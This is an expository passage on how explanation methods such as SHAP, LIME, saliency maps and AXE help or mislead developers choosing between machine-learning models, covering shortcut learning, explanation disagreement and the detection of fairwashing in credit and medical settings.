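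The researchers then made saliency maps, which show feature attributions as highlighted areas of an image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the positive and negative sources.

To check this, the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only about four raised the negative image's odds as much. The patient's position also affected the prediction. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive ones,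 raised the odds about 700-fold.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that testing on outside data is not enough, because two datasets can share a shortcut. In both of their datasets, patients' positions differed between positive and negative images, so a network that relied on position could keep some of its accuracy on the outside data. They argue that hospitals should require explanations before using such models. There is a strong case for using explanations together with outside tests, but in this study the outside test revealed the failure and the explanations helped find its causes. The researchers also had reason to look at the letters, because an earlier study had found that pneumonia models used text on X-rays.

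Looking at only a few explanations is much less useful. In his dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) notes that developers of COVID-19 models had published only one to three saliency maps each, which was unlikely to uncover errors. He also describes shortcuts that researchers found by simpler means. They compared groups of patients and found that models for detecting a collapsed lung relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. They also found that a skin-cancer model relied partly on surgical ink by comparing its outputs before and after marking patients' skin.

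Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training any candidates. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "shortcut detectives", models that each test for one property, such as image sharpness. If a detective can distinguish positive from negative images, that property is a possible shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists. They found none in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though those datasets could still contain shortcuts based on properties that no detective tested.

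### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Early demonstrations suggested that explanations could reveal unexpected shortcuts, as when LIME showed that a classifier was identifying wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo and colleagues tested this claim using models with known shortcuts that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that models would learn to associate it with that class.

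They confirmed that each model had learned the shortcut by measuring its spurious score:

score = share of images that move to the linked class when the shortcut is added

The calculation uses only images that lack the shortcut and that the model had placed in another class. If adding a tag moves 180 of 200 such images, the score is 0.9. Models above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut, and models below 0.1 for every shortcut counted as normal.

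The researchers then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and above 0.75 high similarity. The table gives the results for the tag in the bone-age task. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Attribution method | Tag-reliant model and ideal map, images with tag | Tag-reliant and normal models, images without tag | Normal model and ideal map, images with tag |
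|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The first column of scores shows that the methods could find a tag when the user knew to include it in the image. The last column shows that the methods also tended to raise false alarms by highlighting the tag for a model that ignored it. A reviewer who saw such a map might reject a sound model.

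The middle column represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. A high score in this column means the defective model looks normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods failed this test. Three of the four scores indicate only weak similarity, so a developer comparing candidates might well notice that their maps differ. But the maps could not highlight a tag that was absent from the images, and the developer would not know which model was defective.

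The blurred background was harder to detect with every attribution method. The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user specifies. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user specified them, and raised fewer false alarms, but it missed the blur even when specified.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed models from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Participants who received no warning about possible shortcuts gave a defective model a median rating of 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with none. Explanations made them less confident in the defective model, but not enough to reject it. Among participants who were warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2.

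These results support using explanations to investigate a suspicion, but not to clear a model that nobody suspects. If the developer knows the shortcut and can add it to a case, the spurious score is a more direct test and requires no explanation. The study covered only images, and attributions may work better on tables, where each input has a name and a reviewer can read the whole list. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and concludes that some may be able to detect unknown shortcuts even in images.

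### Using disagreement as a warning

If a developer cannot identify every shortcut in advance, it may help to keep several candidates that rely on different inputs and watch for cases where they disagree. Zuin and Veloso call this a Rashomon ensemble. They train many models on random subsets of the inputs and keep those that are about as accurate as a reference model. They explain each model with SHAP values and cluster models with similar explanations. They also alter some test data and measure how far the models' predictions diverge. They then choose models from the clusters so that the explanations contrast and the responses to the altered data differ, and combine the chosen models' predictions by vote.

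A vote near 50% is a warning that the case may be unlike the training data. Zuin and Veloso also measure the disagreement between two models with

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where P and Q are the probabilities that the models give for each outcome, M is the average of the two, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If two models put the chance of default at 0.55 and 0.45, the result is about 0.005. If they put it at 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.37.

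An earlier paper by Zuin and Veloso, *Ensemble Learning through Rashomon Sets*, compared the ensemble with six standard methods on nine public datasets, sampling 100,000 decision trees. The table gives each AUC and the share of models close to the best.

| Dataset | Near-best share | Best standard method | Rashomon ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 12.4% | 0.888 | 0.911 |
| Diabetes | 17.4% | 0.619 | 0.618 |
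| Heart | 50.3% | 0.834 | 0.839 |
| MADELON | Under 0.5% | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| MAGIC | 19.4% | 0.857 | 0.848 |
| Nursery | 83.2% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Speeddating | Under 0.5% | 0.673 | 0.632 |
| WDBC | 21.5% | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| Wine | 8.9% | 0.802 | 0.805 |

The ensemble won on three of the seven datasets where the near-best share was at least 5%, tied on two and narrowly lost on two, although the paper states that it does better whenever the share is that high. Its largest gain over the best alternative was 0.023, far below the improvement of "up to 0.20+" that both papers claim. It did clearly worse when few models were near the best.

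The researchers also added random noise to five of the datasets and shuffled some of their values, and they report that the ensemble did best in most of these tests. This is useful evidence about accuracy on corrupted data, but real changes in a population are rarely random noise. The researchers measured AUC, not how often disagreement correctly identified an unfamiliar case.

The 50 image classifiers from D'Amour and colleagues differed only in their random seed, but pairs of them disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary images and on 50.9% of images that showed the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Comparing models' predictions can therefore give a developer some warning of failures outside the test data, without sorting the models by their explanations. D'Amour and colleagues caution that a carefully chosen model may do better on changed data than an average that includes models relying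 on misleading patterns.

Agreement between models can also be falsely reassuring. If every positive X-ray in the training data comes from one source, all the models may learn to recognise that source and agree on the wrong answer. Models also often disagree about familiar cases close to the cut-off, so an organisation should record how often its models disagree on ordinary test data and look for a rise above that level.

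Grouping models by explanation also lets experts remove groups that make no sense. In a project with a steelmaker, Zuin and Veloso studied 122 production runs, of which 71 produced at least one defective plate. Metallurgists discarded patterns that did not fit realistic conditions, and the company turned the most relevant remaining patterns into production rules. The company reported that one type of defect fell by more than half, though other changes at the plant may have contributed.

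### Keeping advice to rejected applicants valid

When a lender updates its model, its earlier advice to rejected applicants can also stop working. Acting on a counterfactual explanation, for example by raising a credit score, may take months, and the lender may have retrained its model by then. Researchers call such advice recourse, and consider it valid if the person is approved after following it.

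One solution is to give advice that would satisfy many possible models. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, approximate the Rashomon set around the best model and look for the smallest change to an application that every model in the approximation would accept. For a linear model, the changed application x must satisfy

score(x) − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ t

where t is the cut-off, ε is the tolerance and H describes how quickly the loss rises as the model's coefficients move away from their best values. The square root is the most that any model in the approximation could take off the applicant's score. For a given application, a tolerance four times as large doubles this margin, so the applicant may have to do more.

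Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, object that this puts the whole burden on applicants. In their experiments, more robust advice tended to direct people towards the profiles of typical successful applicants, who mostly belong to the majority. It also tended to widen the differences between groups in how much people had to change. They propose that the lender train several equally accurate replacements and deploy the one that honours the most advice. If a random replacement would approve a particular person with probability p, the chance that at least one of k replacements would do so is

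1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5 and ten models, this is 99.9%. But the lender can deploy only one model for everybody. Suppose 100 applicants have followed their advice, and each has an independent 50% chance of approval under each model. The best of ten models would typically approve about 58 of them, compared with 50 for a random model. The gain is larger if some models are more favourable to all of these applicants, but then the lender may just be choosing a more lenient model, and should check that it doesn't approve too many people who will default.

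Ganesh and colleagues tested the one-model version on 39 datasets, in 7,020 runs. In each run, they trained a model on half of the data and generated advice for the people it rejected. They then trained 100 models on resamples from the other half, kept those within a loss tolerance of 0.01, and chose, from ten or 100 candidates, the model under which the most advice still worked. This improved validity without requiring applicants to do more. It helped most when a moderate share of the advice would have worked under a random replacement, and made little difference when that share was close to zero or one.

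The experiments assume that everyone follows the advice exactly, and some advice still failed after the best model was chosen. When the same amount of advice would still work under two models, but for different people, the lender has to decide whose advice to honour. The method also doesn't assure applicants that the advice will work with other lenders, whereas more robust advice may improve their chances there. A lender using this criterion should record the advice it gives so that it can test each replacement model against that advice before deployment.

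## How explanations mislead without anyone intending it

Suppose SHAP ranks card debt as the main reason one candidate model refused an applicant, and late payments as the main reason another did. If the two models really work differently, this helps a developer choose between them. But the explanation of a single model's decision can also change with the explanation method, the coding of the inputs, or the other applicants that the method uses for comparison. A developer who mistakes such a change for a difference between models may choose the wrong one. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that attributions differed among near-best networks, most of all when training started from different random weights, and that different methods also gave different results for the same network and input.

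### Different models, different explanations

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) measured how much Shapley explanations vary among equally accurate risk models. They used public datasets on missed credit-card payments, serious delinquency and insurance claims. For each dataset, they trained 1,224 models, including logistic regressions and two types of neural network, and kept the best 36. They also trained 100 models that shared the best settings and differed only in their random seed. They explained every model's prediction for the same 1,000 people.

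The table gives the chance that two models have conflicting explanations for the same person. "Different top three" means that the models differ in which three inputs have the largest Shapley values, or in the sign of any of those values. "Contradiction" means that an input in either top three raises the predicted risk in one model and lowers it in the other.

| Dataset | Different top three, seed only | Different top three, best 36 | Contradiction, seed only | Contradiction, best 36 |
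|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card payments | 51.1% | 79.4% | 2.3% | 36.5% |
| Serious delinquency | 35.6% | 59.9% | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| Insurance claims | 43.4% | 76.6% | 0.2% | 13.0% |

The models' decisions were much more alike than their explanations. With a cut-off that accepted half the applicants, two models disagreed on between 4% and 13% of them. How closely two models agreed on a person's risk was also a poor guide to how similar their explanations were, and on two of the datasets there was almost no correlation. A developer therefore can't assume that models which all approve an applicant do so for the same reasons.

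Brunet and colleagues point out that this variation may be a sign of faithful explanations, since accurate accounts of different models should differ. They show how it arises in linear models, where an input's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by its value (measured from the average). The sign reverses when the coefficient does. For two standardised inputs with correlation ρ, and a tolerance ε in mean squared error, the coefficient in a near-best model can be anywhere in the range

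best coefficient ± √(ε / (1 − ρ²))

Suppose the best coefficient is 0.2 and the tolerance is 0.01. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the coefficient ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 across the near-best models, so it is always positive. If the correlation is 0.9, the range is −0.03 to 0.43, so the coefficient is negative in some of them.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a related result about rankings of inputs by overall importance. When two inputs are correlated and interchangeable, near-best models differ in which one they rely on more. A ranking that puts one input ahead of the other therefore can't both match every model and stay the same after retraining. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%. In their example, a credit model was retrained 20 times, and income and the debt-to-income ratio each ranked first about half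 the time.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the averages don't clearly differ. This is good advice for someone studying which inputs matter, but less useful for choosing a model, because the average describes a training procedure rather than any one candidate. They also conclude that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when inputs are correlated, because the result can change with the random seed. That is a problem for an auditor who wants to approve a training procedure. An audit of one fixed model still describes that model, but the lender has to repeat it after every retraining.

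A developer can mistake an accident of training for a property of a type of model. Suppose a neural network relies less on postcode than a set of boosted trees, and the developer has trained each only once. Training each ten times would show whether the difference persists. If the average attribution to postcode ranges from 0.02 to 0.10 among the networks and from 0.03 to 0.11 among the trees, the type of model matters little. The original network may still be the better one to deploy, but the lender can't count on its replacement having the same advantage. The settings a developer tries can also matter. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) finds that the grid of training settings the researchers searched led to differences in which genes appeared important.

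### Different methods, same model

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when several methods explain the same prediction. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said that the raw numbers from different methods aren't comparable, so they compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

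The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the top k inputs. Suppose two methods explain an applicant's predicted risk as follows, with a plus sign for inputs that raise it.

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Card debt (+) | Late payments (+) |
| 2 | Income (−) | Income (+) |
| 3 | Late payments (+) | Age (−) |

The lists share two of three inputs, so feature agreement is 0.67. Only income has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 0.33. Only late payments have the same sign, so sign agreement is also 0.33. No input matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is zero. The other two measures compare how the two methods order a set of inputs that the user chooses. One is a standard rank correlation, and the other is the share of input pairs that both methods put in the same order.

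Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to models of tables, text and images. On COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods agreed more on which five inputs mattered most, but COMPAS has only seven inputs here, so any two lists of five share at least three, and random lists would share 71% of their inputs on average. Disagreement was worse on German Credit, which has 20 inputs, and worse still on news articles, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, but 0.001 between two gradient methods that scored individual pixels.

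The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a risk score is three times the number of late payments plus the number of credit cards, and an applicant has one late payment and five cards. The gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input, is 3 for late payments and 1 for cards. Gradient × Input multiplies each rate by the input's value, giving 3 and 5. SHAP gives 3 and 0 if the reference is a typical applicant with no late payments and five cards. All three are correct. The score is most sensitive to late payments, cards make up the larger part of it, and late payments account for the whole difference from the typical applicant.

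The results on COMPAS fit this account. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case. Gradient × Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference case to the actual one. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Random error is a less likely cause of the disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the results to stabilize. They also suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, since disagreement was at least as high for the neural networks as for logistic regression.

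The researchers then showed pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network to 25 people from universities and companies. In 68% of responses, participants thought the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They favoured KernelSHAP in 67% of disagreements and Gradient × Input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 people who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven had a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two proposed measuring something such as faithfulness. The paper's headline figure of 86%, for practitioners who resolve disagreements arbitrarily or not at all, is 12 of these 14 people, who are too few to tell us much about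 the profession as a whole.

Relying on intuition is particularly risky when choosing a model, because the explanation is meant to reveal behaviour the developer didn't expect. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race. Someone who dismissed that explanation as implausible might deploy a model that relies on race.

Disagreement between explanation methods can also distort a comparison if the developer explains one candidate with LIME and another with SHAP, as may happen when two vendors supply the models. The developer can check for this by running both methods, with the same settings, on both models. If LIME shows less reliance on postcode in the first model and SHAP shows less in the second, the choice of model depends on the method, and the developer has to decide which method answers the question that matters.

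*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This might produce a model that is easier to describe, but the methods can agree and all be wrong. If a developer trained only one of two candidates this way, the greater consistency of its explanations would not be evidence that those explanations are more accurate.

### How the data code each input

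Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, twice explained the same model's prediction of one person's income. When age was given in years, it was the most important input, with a SHAP value of 0.99. When they divided ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range, age fell to fifth place, with a value of 0.37.

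Their simpler example is a rejected loan applicant aged 30, in data where most people are older. Her exact age is unusual, so it can account for much of the difference between the model's prediction for her and the average prediction. If the data record only "below 50" or "50 and above", she is in the same category as most other applicants, and her age seems to explain little, even though the same model rejected her.

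Hwang and colleagues also retrained the model with each coding. Age usually became more important as it was divided into more ranges, and its rank for some people moved by as many as 20 places. Here the change may be real, because a model that receives only broad ranges has less information about age. Merging racial categories and retraining also lowered the average importance of race. But one coding, Asian against everyone else, raised the importance of race among the few people for whom it was still the most important input.

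Software often splits a category such as race into several yes-or-no columns, which makes rankings harder to compare. If four race columns each have a SHAP value of −0.05 for one applicant and income has a value of −0.12, income ranks first, although race contributes −0.20 in total. The analyst should add up the SHAP values of a feature's columns before ranking it.

These effects could lead a lender to prefer a model that groups age into five bands over one that uses age in years, because age looks less important in the first. The lender can check with a flip test, which changes applicants' ages, say from 30 to 60, in each model's own coding and counts how many decisions change. If the counts are about the same, the difference between the models' importance charts comes mainly from how age is coded.

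### The reference data

Shapley values start from an average prediction, so they depend on the reference group, the people over whom the analyst averages. For example, suppose a linear model predicts lower risk for people with higher incomes. An income of $50,000 counts in an applicant's favour if the reference group is all applicants, who earn $45,000 on average, but against the applicant if the group is approved applicants, who earn $65,000 on average. Both results are correct, but a rejected applicant probably wants the comparison with approved applicants.

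Brunet and colleagues explained all their models against two references, a single average applicant and a sample of 100 people from the training data. The choice of reference changed how consistent the models appeared. Among the best 36 models for credit-card payments, the chance of a contradiction in the top three was 46.6% against the average applicant and 36.5% against the sample. For serious delinquency, the sample gave more contradictions, 11.1% compared with 6.6%. They used the same 100 people for every explanation because a new sample would have introduced differences unrelated to the models.

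A poor choice of reference can completely hide a gap between groups. If the analyst explains men's scores against other men and women's scores against other women, additivity makes the attributions in each group average to zero, however large the gap between men and women. A candidate model with a gap of 20 points would look the same as one with a gap of two. The analyst can detect this by adding up the mean attributions for each group and comparing the difference between the two totals with the actual gap in mean scores. If they don't match, the groups had different references.

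The same problem can arise when comparing candidate models if each vendor uses its own customers as the reference. The developer should recalculate both sets of attributions against a single reference group that suits the question.

### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

The simple models that LIME fits may match the original model more closely for some people than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured this on four datasets. It defined faithfulness as the share of people for whom the simple model and the original gave the same yes-or-no answer. The table gives the average difference in LIME's faithfulness between groups, in percentage points.

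| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 |

For one racial group in the bar-exam data, LIME's explanations of the neural network were 21.4 points less faithful than the average. A developer who checked only the average could easily miss this, because overall faithfulness was above 85% for every model. Simple models that imitate the original across the whole dataset also had gaps, of up to 13.5 points from the average.

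SHAP had no gaps when it used all the inputs, because its attributions always add up to the prediction. This result is weaker than it looks, because a correct total doesn't guarantee that SHAP divides it correctly among the inputs. When the researchers limited explanations to fewer inputs, as developers often do to keep them readable, SHAP had significant gaps too.

Popoola and Sheppard cite evidence that explanations are systematically worse for minorities, but Balagopalan and colleagues found that the smallest group did not always have the worst explanations. In the income data, faithfulness for the sex with worse explanations was 6.9 points below average, a third of the gap between the sexes. Because the average lies closer to the larger group, this implies that the explanations were worse for men, who make up about two-thirds of that dataset.

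Balagopalan and colleagues also prove how such errors affect a judgement about fairness. If an error is the simple model's prediction minus the original's, then

apparent gap − true gap = mean error in one group − mean error in the other

Suppose a candidate model approves 70% of men and 50% of women, but the simple models LIME uses to explain it would approve 64% and 56%. The gap would appear to be eight points instead of 20. A second candidate with a true gap of 15 points, which LIME's models reproduce accurately, would look less fair than the first. The developer would see the mistake by measuring approval rates directly.

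Errors that cancel out within a group are harder to notice. For the neural network that predicted income, the mean errors for men and women differed by only 0.8 points, although faithfulness differed by 20.6 points. LIME would therefore have given nearly the right gap in average predictions while misdescribing many individual decisions. A developer using it to look for proxies might clear a candidate because the explanations failed for the people the proxy affected. Calculating faithfulness separately for each group would reveal this weakness, but not which inputs LIME had weighted wrongly.

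Training LIME's simple models with extra weight on the cases they first got wrong narrowed the neural networks' gaps on three of the datasets, but not on the reoffending dataset. The researchers also simulated an admissions officer who relies on explanations, and found that decisions became less equal when the explanations were less equal. They took their assumptions about human behaviour from studies of a different task, so this result is only suggestive.

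### What attributions cannot establish

Even with the right coding and reference data, an attribution may not answer a developer's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* for methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for additivity. With a linear method, if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a fairly flexible class, such as neural networks.

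Suppose two models predict risk from debt alone. Both predict 0.6 for an applicant with $5,000 of debt, and both have an average prediction of 0.4. Any complete method must attribute the whole difference, +0.2, to debt in both models. But at $5,500, the first model predicts 0.7 and the second predicts 0.5, with higher predictions elsewhere that keep its average at 0.4. The attribution therefore can't show whether a little more debt would raise or lower this applicant's predicted risk.

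The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose an analyst uses attributions to decide whether a small increase in an input raises the prediction. Across all the models in a flexible class, the analyst's guaranteed rate of detecting such an effect plus their guaranteed rate of recognising its absence cannot exceed 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves. The result applies to questions about recourse, such as how income affects an applicant's predicted chance of default, and about shortcuts, such as whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

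The theorem limits what the methods can guarantee, but SHAP can still do better than guessing for some models. In a linear model, for example, an attribution and the reference value together show whether raising the input raises the prediction. SHAP can also still be used to divide a gap in mean scores among inputs, because that division is arithmetic and implies nothing about what would happen if an input changed. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe the theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

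A developer who wants to know what would happen if an input changed can change it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that simple repeated tests like this can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Suppose a lender prefers one of two models because SHAP shows debt counting against rejected applicants, and expects that model to predict lower risk for people who pay off their debts. The lender can lower each applicant's debt by $500 and count how often the predicted risk falls. If it falls for 60% of applicants under the preferred model and 95% under the other, the lender should reconsider.

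Such tests take little computation when they vary only a few inputs. Trying ten levels of debt for 1,000 applicants takes 10,000 predictions, but trying every combination of ten levels for each of six inputs would take a million predictions per applicant. As with the flip test, the changed cases also have to make sense, so the lender shouldn't create applicants whose card debt is larger than their total debt.

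## Testing an explanation before relying on it

A developer can also deliberately build a model so that standard explanations hide its use of a protected feature, a practice researchers call fairwashing. The risk is greatest when a lender buys its models, because the vendor that wants the sale may also supply the explanations.

A vendor can mislead a buyer without altering the model, by choosing which explanation to show. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that a single rejection often has several valid counterfactual explanations, and a provider can often pick one that leaves out sensitive features. Suppose a model rejected an applicant but would have approved them if they had $5,000 less debt, or if they belonged to another group. A vendor who mentions only the debt says nothing false, but hides that group membership also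 affected the decision. The buyer can prevent this by producing the explanations itself, or by setting the rule for choosing among them before anyone sees the results.

### Three kinds of test

One kind of test compares an explanation with a reference that the analyst believes is correct. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "correct". A reference can list the inputs that determine the outcome, or the inputs that the model uses. If late payments lead to default but a model doesn't use them, an explanation that lists late payments describes borrowers correctly but not the model. An analyst choosing between models needs the second kind of reference.

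For a logistic regression, analysts often use the model's coefficients as the reference and score explanations with measures such as feature agreement and rank agreement. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that the coefficients are the same for every applicant, while explanations of individual decisions should differ. The measures also depend only on the order and sign of the inputs' weights. Suppose one model gives debt and late payments weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.98. An explanation that ranks debt first and gives both inputs a positive sign gets a perfect score for both models, although only the second makes much use of late payments. This approach also can't be used for a neural network, which has no such coefficients.

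A second kind of test alters the inputs that an explanation calls important and measures how much the model's output changes. The usual measure is the prediction gap on important features, or PGI:

PGI = average of | f(x) − f(x with its n most important inputs altered) |

PGU is the same calculation for the n least important inputs. A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

PGI depends on how far the analyst alters the inputs. In an example from Rawal and colleagues, a model outputs yes if the first of its two inputs is above zero and ignores the second. In the case to be explained, both inputs are 2. With random noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to the first input, the output almost never changes, so PGI is close to zero and the first input looks as irrelevant as the second. With a standard deviation of 2, the output changes about 16% of the time, but more of the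 altered cases are unlike any real ones. PGI also alters cases in nearly the same way as LIME, so an explanation method can score well because it resembles the test.

The third kind of test measures how well the inputs named in an explanation predict the model's output. If the explanation for a decision on an application is the applicant's debt, then other applicants with similar debts should mostly have received the same decision. This test uses only real cases and the model's predictions for them.

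### Three principles and a method

Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for judging such tests. "Local contextualization" requires a test to allow different explanations for different cases. "Model relativism" requires it to allow the best explanation to change when the model changes, even if the two models make similar predictions. "On-manifold evaluation" requires the score to depend only on the model's behavior on realistic cases. They find that the reference measures violate the first two principles, and that PGI and PGU violate the third.

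Their own method, AXE, is a test of the predictive kind. It works as follows:

1. Take one case and its explanation, and select the n inputs with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Using only those inputs, find the k most similar cases in the data.
3. Look up the model's predictions for those k cases and take the majority.
4. Check whether the majority matches the model's prediction for the original case.
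5. Repeat this for every case, using that case's own explanation. The AXE score is the share of matches.

Suppose a model approves anyone whose debt is below $5,000, and ignores how long people have lived at their address.

| Applicant | Debt | Years at address | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | 6 | Approve |
| 2 | $1,000 | 1 | Approve |
| 3 | $3,000 | 12 | Approve |
| 4 | $4,000 | 7 | Approve |
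| 5 | $8,000 | 5 | Refuse |
| 6 | $9,000 | 6 | Refuse |
| 7 | $10,000 | 4 | Refuse |

One explanation of the decision on applicant 1 ranks debt as the most important input, and another ranks years at address first. With n = 1 and k = 3, the nearest applicants by debt are 2, 3 and 4. The model approved all three, which matches its decision on applicant 1. The nearest by years at address are 4, 5 and 6, and the model refused two of them, so the second explanation fails. Across all seven applicants, debt gives seven matches and years at address gives three, for AXE scores of 1.00 and 0.43. The analyst should leave each applicant out of their own comparison, because they would otherwise be their own nearest neighbour.

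The analyst also has to choose n and k. An explanation that names more inputs will usually predict the output better, so the analyst must either use the same n for every explanation compared or calculate the score for every possible n and combine the results. In experiments on four datasets, Rawal and colleagues found that scores with one, three, five and nine neighbours broadly agreed. They also included an explainer that assigned importance at random. None of the earlier measures reliably ranked it worst, and PGI and PGU ranked it particularly well.

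AXE ignores signs, so it cannot settle every conflict between explanations. For the diabetes patient on whom SHAP and LIME disagreed about the effect of body mass index, the SHAP explanation scored 1.0 and the LIME explanation 0.6, with four inputs and five neighbours. SHAP's four inputs were therefore better at picking out patients with the same prediction, but the scores don't show whether SHAP had the direction of the effect right. An analyst can check the direction by changing the patient's body mass index and running the model again.

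### AXE against deliberately misleading models

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE, PGI and PGU on models that other researchers had designed to mislead LIME or SHAP. The models based their decisions on a protected feature, favouring men on German Credit and white people on COMPAS and on Communities and Crime, a dataset about crime rates in US communities. Each model had one or two false features, which the misleading explanations would present as important.

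The researchers wrote the explanations by hand. One set named the protected feature as the most important input, another named a false feature, and a third named one of the remaining inputs. A measure passed if it scored the true explanations above all the false ones.

| Dataset | Method misled, false features | AXE, protected feature | AXE, false features | AXE, other inputs | PGI passed | PGU passed |
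|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | LIME, one | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.617 | No | Yes |
| German Credit | SHAP, one | 0.990 | 0.690 | 0.622 | Yes | Yes |
| COMPAS | LIME, one | 0.992 | 0.739 | 0.534 | Yes | No |
| COMPAS | SHAP, one | 0.968 | 0.761 | 0.527 | No | No |
| COMPAS | LIME, two | 0.990 | 0.739, 0.735 | 0.533 | Yes | No |
| COMPAS | SHAP, two | 0.956 | 0.746, 0.731 | 0.531 | No | No |
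| Communities and Crime | LIME, one | 1.000 | 0.765 | 0.793 | Yes | No |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP, one | 0.985 | 0.765 | 0.790 | Yes | No |
| Communities and Crime | LIME, two | 0.995 | 0.760, 0.760 | 0.792 | Yes | Yes |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP, two | 0.955 | 0.760, 0.755 | 0.781 | Yes | No |

AXE passed all ten comparisons. The perturbation measures failed half of theirs, with three failures for PGI and seven for PGU. Rawal and colleagues attribute these failures to how closely PGI and PGU resemble LIME and SHAP, so a model designed to make the explanations misleading can also make the test results misleading.

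PGI did worse than its seven passes suggest. In the two COMPAS comparisons that it passed, it scored race, the protected feature, at 0.006 and the other inputs at 0.067 and 0.075. An analyst who ranked all the inputs by PGI would not have suspected race. If we also require the protected feature to score above the other inputs, PGI passes only the four comparisons on Communities and Crime, PGU passes two, and AXE still passes all ten.

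Rawal and colleagues describe this as a 100% success rate at detecting fairwashing. The rate comes from ten comparisons on three datasets, all involving the same kind of deception and models that relied almost entirely on one feature. A lender is more likely to encounter a model that gives some weight to a protected feature alongside dozens of other inputs.

### When AXE credits the wrong input

An input can predict a model's output even if the model doesn't use it. If a model decides by race, and postcode matches race for 95% of applicants, an explanation that names only postcode will score about 0.95. In the experiment, the true explanation sometimes scored no higher than 0.955. If postcode matched race perfectly, the postcode explanation and the true one would have the same score.

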